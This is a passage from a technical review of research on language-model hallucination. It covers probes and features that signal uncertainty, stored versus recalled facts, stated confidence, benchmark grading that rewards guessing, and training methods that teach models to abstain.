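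Real models face a similar loss. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers, or about 390 of the 750 it would give to 1,000 questions. The loss of right answers was about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

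Yona and colleagues conclude that most progress on factual questions has come from giving models more knowledge, rather than from making them better at recognizing what they don't know. They conjecture that models may never separate truths from errors perfectly. The simulation shows why a signal clearly better than chance may still be too weak for developers to use without unacceptable trade-offs, but it doesn't establish the conjecture.

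### Reading the signal from a model's activations

Early evidence came from asking models about their own answers. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed models answers they had produced, asked whether each was true, and used the probability assigned to "true" as a measure of confidence, which was fairly well calibrated. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly.

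Later researchers looked at activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes text. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether an answer was right, using four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The probes were most accurate when they used the activations at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier studies had usually probed the end of the reply or of the question.

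The table gives the AUROC of several methods for the two models' chat versions.

| Source of the confidence score | Mistral, trivia | Llama, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
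| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

A probe at the end of the question does much better than chance, so some of the signal exists before the model writes anything. This is strong evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that transformers have no usable signal of what they don't know. The probe at the answer also outperforms asking the model, so the activations contain information about errors that the model's verdict doesn't include.

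It is less clear what the probes detect. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model can improve its reliability without any self-knowledge, by giving lower confidence to questions that seem difficult. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes that probes draw on two separate flows of information. It tested this on 12 models by blocking the flow from the question's key words and observing how the probes' predictions changed. One type of signal came from the generated answer itself. A signal based on how hard a question looks will fail when an easy-looking question concerns a fact the model never learned, so the type of signal can matter even to a developer who only wants to filter out errors.

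### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so to learn whether a signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and observe the result. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

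They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones, for all four entity types. The "unknown" feature was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and on an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The larger models showed similar but weaker effects.

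Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet changing them altered refusals in the chat model. Post-training apparently taught the model to decline based on a signal that pretraining had already produced. This supports the idea that developers can change a model's willingness to abstain without first teaching it to assess its own knowledge.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known entities and known answers suppress it. The name Michael Jordan strongly activates these "known" features, so the model answers that Jordan plays basketball. The model declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, because the unfamiliar name doesn't strongly activate them. When the researchers artificially strengthened the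 "known answer" features, the model said Batkin played a seemingly random sport.

The same circuit can fail on half-familiar names. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The "known entity" features were weakly active, which was enough to suppress the default refusal even though the model did not know a correct title. Suppressing those features eventually made it decline. It had declined without any intervention when asked about a less well-known researcher.

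The signal in this case concerned the name rather than the fact the user wanted. Li's results suggest this mismatch could be common, since models often got a prominent institution's name right but not its founding year. The circuit is also only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not stop the model from answering about Jordan.

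Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether a particular answer is right. The best one they found in an older Gemma 2B chat model is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, and it had an AUROC of 0.73. Yona and colleagues' simulation suggests that, at that AUROC, removing most errors would also remove about half of the right answers.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

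In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict errors in six models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions, then kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They trained a classifier on the neurons' contributions to the answer, with a penalty that made it rely on as few neurons as possible. The classifier selected fewer than one neuron in a thousand.

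These classifiers were right 70–84% of the time on trivia and 66–76% on biomedical questions when tested on balanced sets of new answers, where guessing would score 50%. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", the classifiers for five models scored 72–97%, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B scored only 43%. Classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons scored 56–68% on trivia, so other neurons also carry information about errors.

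Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, for example by describing a cat's feathers. The models also became more likely to follow misleading text, abandon right answers when users objected, and comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote a general tendency to satisfy the user, which includes guessing. That makes the neurons hard to use as a fix, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that just turning them down doesn't control hallucination well enough while keeping the model helpful.

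*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, and again found that a few neurons could predict errors. For Gemma, AUROC was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine. But none of the 22 neurons selected across Gemma's three datasets was selected for all three, and 19 of them closely matched unselected neurons in their activity. The classifier had picked a few of the many neurons that carry the same signal, rather than the place where hallucination originates.

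The intervention also had very little effect. Switching off nine supposed hallucination neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while intervening on random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. The two studies' methods differ somewhat, since Gao and colleagues changed only neurons that predicted wrong answers, while Cavus and colleagues used every neuron their classifier gave any weight. Both studies give stronger evidence that neurons can be used to detect errors than that editing neurons removes them.

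### Missing facts and facts that fail to surface

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Two tasks tested whether a model had stored a fact. In both, the model saw the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact and then, without reasoning first, had to either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. In the recall test, the model answered four questions without the text. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, two questions asked where the band played its first gig, in different words, and two asked which band played its first gig there. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact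 counted as stored if the model passed either storage task, but it counted as recalled only if the model passed all four questions.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning and 11–12% when they reasoned first. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. As models grew, more of their errors came from failed recall, which reached 40% of facts without reasoning and 33% with it.

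Rare facts were often stored but hard to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. Most models also did worse on reversed questions, such as naming the band when given the club. This gap disappeared when they could choose from a list of answers, which suggests that they had stored the connection but could not retrieve it.

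Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that these models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. Orgad and colleagues found a similar gap in smaller models, whose activations sometimes favoured the right answer even though the model repeatedly gave a wrong one.

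The size of the recall problem depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as unrecalled even when the model fails only one reversed question and passes the other three. The introductory text, about 100 words long, may also help a model guess a fact it has not stored. Wikipedia is a favourable source because developers are likely to include it in training. Li's more obscure questions suggest that missing facts remain common outside Wikipedia.

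Even so, the study weakens the assumption that fixing a factual error always requires storing more knowledge. Longer reasoning can help with some errors, and the strongest models could access 10–20% of the facts only by reasoning, but it takes a lot of compute. To use it selectively, a model has to detect that its first answer is unreliable, which again requires discrimination between right and wrong answers.

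### Confidence that models state in words

Most users can't see a model's activations, so they depend on its stated confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions from two datasets and give a confidence from 0 to 100. Every model's median confidence was between 80 and 100 on both datasets. The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 family on school science questions.

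| Parameters | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 49.7 points | 0.52 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 21.0 points | 0.49 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 22.9 points | 0.55 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 4.3 points | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 2.3 points | 0.66 |

The larger models look much better calibrated because their accuracy rises towards a stated confidence that was already high in the smaller models. They improve much less at assigning higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, and the best AUROC in the study was 0.66. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.51, so its stated confidence gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong.

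Adjusting the stated confidence afterwards doesn't solve this. A developer could map every stated 95 to 60 and every stated 90 to 45, which might make the average confidence match the accuracy. But the answers would stay in the same order of confidence, so a threshold could only split them in the same ways as before. Shen proves that this holds for every strictly increasing adjustment. Shen also looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate below 20% with high statistical confidence, and found one for only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, and for none when the limit was 10%.

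This seems to support the view that reliability improves only with capability, although a model's stated confidence may poorly reflect a better internal signal. Shen measured an AUROC of 0.54 for Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence on science questions, while Cavus and colleagues got 0.81 on trivia with a classifier that used a handful of the same model's neurons. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, and Cavus and colleagues trained the classifier only on questions that the model had always or never answered correctly. The models are also small, and larger ones may report their confidence better.

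*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models, including several recent commercial ones, without search or reasoning. The 3,000 questions were about invented entities, events after a model's training, very obscure facts, and values deleted from a supplied document. Each model's score combined how often it abstained or hedged, how often it avoided an unqualified false answer, and how well its confidence matched its accuracy when it did answer. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

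Reading ability doesn't explain the spread. When the researchers restored the deleted values, the models answered 99.2% of the document questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini made no errors on that test but ranked twelfth on the composite, abstaining or hedging on only 28% of the main questions. When it answered, it had the second-best match between confidence and accuracy. Across the 14 models, the researchers found no reliable link between restraint and calibration, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate one.

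These results show that restraint varies widely among models that can all handle a simple task. They are weaker evidence about discrimination, because a model that abstained on nearly everything would do well on most questions. Only the document questions have matching versions that a model ought to answer. The automatic classifier also understated the restraint rate by about 14 percentage points on average in a sample that people checked, and its errors differed between model families. The same four Claude models still ranked highest under human labels.

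### Whether the signals transfer to new topics

A detector trained on trivia is of limited use if it fails on medicine or law. Much of the seemingly contradictory evidence on whether detectors transfer can be reconciled by separating changes of topic from changes of skill. Ferrando and colleagues found features that work for players, films, cities and songs. Gao and colleagues' detectors carried over from trivia to biomedicine. Cavus and colleagues trained on each of their three datasets and tested on the others, and the results were always better than chance. All of these tasks involve recalling facts.

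Orgad and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment analysis and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills. On other tasks, the probes did no better than simple scores based on the model's output probabilities. The researchers conclude that models contain several distinct signals of truth rather than a universal one.

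Developers may therefore be able to build one detector for many kinds of factual question, but they can't assume that it will also catch errors in reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's failure on invented entities shows that a detector may not transfer even between kinds of factual question. Yona and colleagues doubt that any single signal covers all obscure facts. They acknowledge the opposing view that the information is in the model and better probes will extract it, and current experiments don't settle the matter.

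### False beliefs that a model holds firmly

Errors are hardest to detect when a model is as confident in them as in its right answers. Guo and Li's analysis predicts some errors of this kind in any model with limited memory. Others come from false statements repeated in the training text. Shen's second dataset, TruthfulQA, contains questions for which a common misconception suggests a wrong answer. The smallest Qwen model got 22% of these right, below the roughly 26% expected from random guessing, but its median confidence was at least 80. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the threshold that met the 20% error limit let through 99.8% of the science questions but only 44% of the TruthfulQA questions.

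Yona and colleagues propose that models should express doubt instead of always choosing between answering and abstaining. Suppose a model has a group of answers that are each 60% likely to be right. Abstaining on all of them removes the errors but also the correct answers. Presenting them as uncertain keeps the correct answers without stating the errors as fact. To do this, the model only has to report its internal confidence, not identify every error.

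This doesn't help when the model's internal confidence is misplaced. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will remove them. Some repeated errors can still be detected, however. Orgad and colleagues trained probes that could predict whether a model would make the same mistake consistently or produce many different wrong answers. If a probe can recognise a consistent mistake, a developer may be able to block it. If an error looks like a right answer in both the model's activations and its stated confidence, only checking it against an outside source can catch it.

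## How grading and reinforcement learning reward guessing

Even when a model has a usable signal that its answer is wrong, it will withhold that answer only if it has been trained to. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models encourage guessing instead, because they give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. This half of their argument, which concerns post-training, supports treating hallucination as separate from general capability, since developers can change a scoring rule without making a model more capable.

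### Why guessing pays under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 10% sure of its best answer has an expected score of 0.1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. On 1,000 such questions, guessing earns about 100 points but produces about 900 false statements, all of which the model would avoid by abstaining.

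The advantage of guessing shrinks as a model's doubt grows, but Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. This is because when there are finitely many possible answers and one is right, at least one must have some chance of being right, so giving it has an expected score above zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point.

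For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then told the models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to always answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
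| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to always answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction made GPT-5-mini behave much like o4-mini. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more of every 100 questions, and roughly 9% of these extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. The extra answers still moved its accuracy from below o4-mini's to above it. The weights were the same in both runs, so errors rose sharply because the model was less willing to abstain, not because it knew less. Most of the gap between the two models in the first run seems to have the same explanation.

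### How ten leading benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also surveyed ten prominent benchmarks in June 2025. They took eight from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Nine of the ten grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

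The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly false answer.

Most of these benchmarks test mathematics, reasoning or coding rather than recall of facts, but the same problem can arise there. On SWE-bench, a broken repair gets the same score as a message saying the model could not find a working one, although a programmer would much rather have the message. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but this does not solve the problem, because a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would have a perfect calibration score.

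### A penalty tied to a stated threshold

The proposed remedy is to write a confidence threshold t into each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering under the rule from Terven and colleagues is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is again positive only when p is above t. The table shows this score at four levels of confidence.

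| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | 10% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question. A model that is 80% sure should answer if the confidence threshold is 75% and abstain if it is 90%, so it needs the threshold to choose well.

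When the threshold t is stated, the best policy, whatever its value, is to answer if the probability of being right is above t and abstain if it is below. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without requiring the model to report a probability. A behaviourally calibrated model should not have an average score below zero, because it gives only answers with a positive expected score.

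By this standard, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were overconfident on SimpleQA. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four averaged below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Even so, when a wrong answer lost 1 point, stating this penalty in the question raised Grok 4's average from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, with no further training.

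The experiment also tested whether stated penalties would make developers more willing to adopt the consistency check described earlier, which reduces hallucination by having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. With the scoring unstated, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would count against it on an ordinary leaderboard. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. It also helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but there the researchers had changed it to choose the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so that result does not show that abstaining can raise a model's score under accuracy grading.

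### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence on whether post-training makes models more overconfident in practice is the pair of GPT-4 plots mentioned earlier, from OpenAI's 2023 technical report. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.7 percentage points for the base model and about 7.4 points after reinforcement learning. The plots don't show which part of post-training caused the change.

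Right-or-wrong rewards could make a model overconfident. Suppose a well-calibrated base model gives one date a probability of 10% and each of 90 other dates a probability of 1%. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, it scores an average of 0.1 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.019 points per question. If it always gives the most likely date, it averages 0.1. Reinforcement learning on many such questions therefore pushes the probability of the most likely date towards 100%, although that date is right only 10% of the time.

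In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed such a shift when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. On competition problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already very overconfident before this training, which made it somewhat more so. Under such rewards, spreading probability over several correct responses would score just as well as putting it all on one, although Ma and colleagues argue that putting it all on one is the best strategy.

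*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted the wrong answers to which a model had assigned an average probability of at least 95% per token. Each base model made between 38 and 104 of these confident errors, and each post-trained version made between 560 and 2,061. Accuracy was also 8–11 percentage points lower after post-training. A method that looks for disagreement among repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones. Post-trained models may still contain information about whether their answers are right, since the probes that Orgad and colleagues trained worked well on such models.

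The exact counts should be read with caution, because the paper reports 1,768 confident errors for the post-trained Qwen3-8B in its main comparison but 924 in a test of prompt formats. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, but their figures suggest that the chat format also matters a great deal. When they gave three post-trained models the plain prompts used for base models, the increase shrank by about 50% to 85%. The remainder was still four to fourteen times the base models' count.

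Right-or-wrong rewards cannot explain all of that remainder. In a series of checkpoints built on Llama 3.1 8B, the number of confident errors rose from 258 after training on example replies to 621 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, then to 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. More of the rise came from training on the pairs than from reinforcement learning.

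### Reasoning training and hallucination

Concern about reasoning models grew in April 2025, when OpenAI published test results for o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the older o1 answered 47% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 16%. The newer o3 answered more questions correctly (59%) but had a higher hallucination rate (33%), while o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures (36% and 48%). OpenAI said it expected more hallucination from o4-mini because smaller models know less. It said o3 made more claims overall, so it made more right ones and more wrong ones, and that understanding the cause would take more research.

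If both figures are shares of all questions, o3 attempted 92% of them and o1 attempted 63%. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. That is a clear improvement under accuracy grading, but with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, o1 would lead by 31 to 26.

Broader comparisons of reasoning models with ordinary ones seem to conflict. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that four models trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning became more accurate on two sets of factual questions, while models trained with only one of these stages tended to become less accurate. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found more hallucination on three benchmarks in models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning or on long reasoning traces. One of its comparisons was between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.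 *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (January 2026) still described the effect of the full two-stage training as debated.

Part of the conflict may come from the measures, because accuracy and the number of wrong answers can rise together, as they did from o1 to o3. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) also criticizes these comparisons because the paired models differ in data, rewards and training methods all at once. It recommends starting from one checkpoint, assigning different rewards at random, and keeping everything else fixed.

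Experiments on the same model before and after training come closer to this. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They rewarded only right answers, although every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. In one, someone had written consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erased one. The question gave the average of the remaining numbers but left out that the list started at 1. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

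After this training, the models declined only 0–16% of the unanswerable questions, well below their earlier rates. Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Three of the models now declined 70–99% of the unanswerable test questions, though the smallest still declined no more than 35%. Accuracy on most sets of answerable problems fell by 5 percentage points or less, but on one small set it fell by as much as 10. This suggests that the choice of rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, suppressed abstention. The size of the effect may differ for questions of recall, because a missing condition in a mathematics problem may be easier to detect than a missing fact in the model's memory. *KARL* (2026), citing earlier studies, also reports that right-or-wrong rewards tend to make models more confident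 and less likely to abstain.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If one of eight answers is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions, the average reward is 0.125. The right answer is above average, and the wrong answers and abstentions are all equally far below it. Training therefore discourages abstaining as strongly as answering wrongly, even if the right answer was a lucky guess. If none of the eight is right, all the rewards are equal and the question has no effect on training.

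The reward also applies to the reasoning before the answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and then answers correctly. The reward makes the whole text more likely, including the false statement. In mathematics, trying and rejecting an approach can lead to the solution, but listing false facts does little to help with simple recall.

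To measure the effect, Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models with reinforcement learning on factual questions and extracted false statements from the reasoning in rewarded replies. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and recorded how often later versions of the model chose the falsehood. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements about questions outside the training set. The rise was almost the same for statements the model had retracted. The effect was strongest for hard questions, and the models also became less likely to abstain when asked about the rewarded falsehoods.

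A rise of about 5 points is modest, and choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than volunteering it. But the models also became more likely to generate the false statements, and GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, found a false fact in 25–55% of the sentences in their reasoning. This is a different problem from a low threshold for answering. If training makes a model more confident in a falsehood, a stricter threshold may no longer stop the model from stating it.

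### Whether new leaderboards would change training

Base models make false statements before anyone grades them, because fitting the training text is enough to produce errors about rare facts. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and OpenAI's post says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They claim that grading helps hallucinations persist through post-training. Better scoring could then teach a model to withhold a guess, but would not teach it the missing fact.

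A harder objection is that developers choose their own training rewards, so they can penalise errors whatever the leaderboards do. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) does this using stated confidence thresholds. Kalai and colleagues reply that benchmark scores influence the choice of data, architecture and algorithms throughout development, so a method that lowers accuracy is less likely to be adopted. This is plausible, but their experiment measures what the scores reward and doesn't test how companies make decisions. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which had slightly lower accuracy but far fewer errors than o4-mini, before it called for leaderboards to change.

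Under new scoring, a model might also learn to abstain only when a question states a penalty, and continue to guess in ordinary conversation, where users rarely mention one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without stated scoring are closer to real use.

Since September 2025, penalties for wrong answers have spread mainly through new measures, such as the AA-Omniscience index and a similar net score in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Established benchmarks show less sign of change. The *Nature* version, published in April 2026, lists the same ten benchmarks with the same grading, although its survey still dates from June 2025.

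Artificial Analysis now gives the hallucination rate a small weight in its Intelligence Index, which also changes the incentive on AA-Omniscience. The Abstainer in the earlier invented example would raise its Intelligence Index score by answering another question only if its answer were more than about 45% likely to be right.

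## Training models to say they do not know, and what it costs

Developers can train models to abstain without waiting for leaderboards to change. Since 2023, researchers have tried fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning, and filters that check a finished answer. If hallucination is separable in the causal sense, these methods should reduce wrong answers without reducing right answers or weakening the model's other skills. Most of the studies counted right and wrong answers, but few tested other skills.

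### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described an early method in *R-Tuning*. They ran a model through a set of training questions and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned the model on the same questions with their correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. This taught the model to express doubt about the kinds of question it tended to miss.

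*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning in a simpler form, in which "I don't know" replaces the answer as the training target for every question the model cannot answer.

R-Tuning's main results are average precision scores, which rise when a model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. For LLaMA 13B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the score was 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On subjects left out of training, the scores were 77.4 and 67.4. On unfamiliar subjects from another dataset, however, LLaMA 7B scored slightly lower after R-Tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. The main experiments did not test unrelated skills.

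Ordinary fine-tuning can cause hallucination when the training answers contain facts that are new to the model. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a Google model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. The same year, Katie Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model tends to answer unfamiliar questions with the kind of reply that followed unfamiliar questions in its training examples. It produces a specific date or name if those replies contained specific dates and names, and abstains if they were "I don't know".

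In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on correct answers to questions from the CRAG dataset, then tested it on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, without giving it documents to consult. Its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2% of all questions. About two-thirds of the increase came from the model no longer abstaining on any question, and the rest came from a fall in right answers, from 32.1% to 24.8%.

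Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabelled the target as "I don't know" if none was right. Training on these targets reduced wrong answers to 33.5%, but it also reduced right answers by more than a third from their level before training, to 19.9%, a failure known as over-abstention.

### Rewarding abstention above a wrong answer

TruthRL itself uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For the earlier group of eight sampled replies, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is now −0.5, so the abstentions score above average and training makes them more likely. If six of the eight were right, one wrong and one an abstention, the average would be 0.625 and training would make abstaining less likely. The same reward therefore pushes the model towards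 abstaining on hard questions and answering easy ones.

On the four datasets, this reduced Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen2.5-7B lost more right answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

Comparing a model trained to abstain with its own starting point understates the loss in accuracy, because training can also be used to raise accuracy. When Wei and colleagues gave abstentions the same reward as wrong answers, Llama reached 36.7% accuracy and Qwen 28.6%, although both then guessed at nearly everything. Training the models to abstain left Llama about 6 points below that level and Qwen about 10.

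For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study, wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% and right answers stayed at about 51%. GPT-5 got more of the same questions wrong (28.3%), but it also got many more right (about 65%).

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a reward that needs no answer key. They trained on real requests from chatbot users, for which they had collected relevant web pages. A second model compared each reply with these pages, and the reply scored 1 if it contained no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so a model that always abstained would receive a perfect reward. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model prevents this. When the researchers made that penalty too weak, the model learned to give very short, uninformative replies.

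Training with a suitable penalty cut the share of questions Qwen3-8B got wrong on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, from 71.2% to 26.8%. The share it got right also fell, from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues then told the model to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. This suggests that training had not erased the facts behind the lost right answers and had added almost no new ones. Nearly all of the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions.

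### When training collapses into refusal

A penalty for errors can also teach a model to refuse questions that it could easily answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

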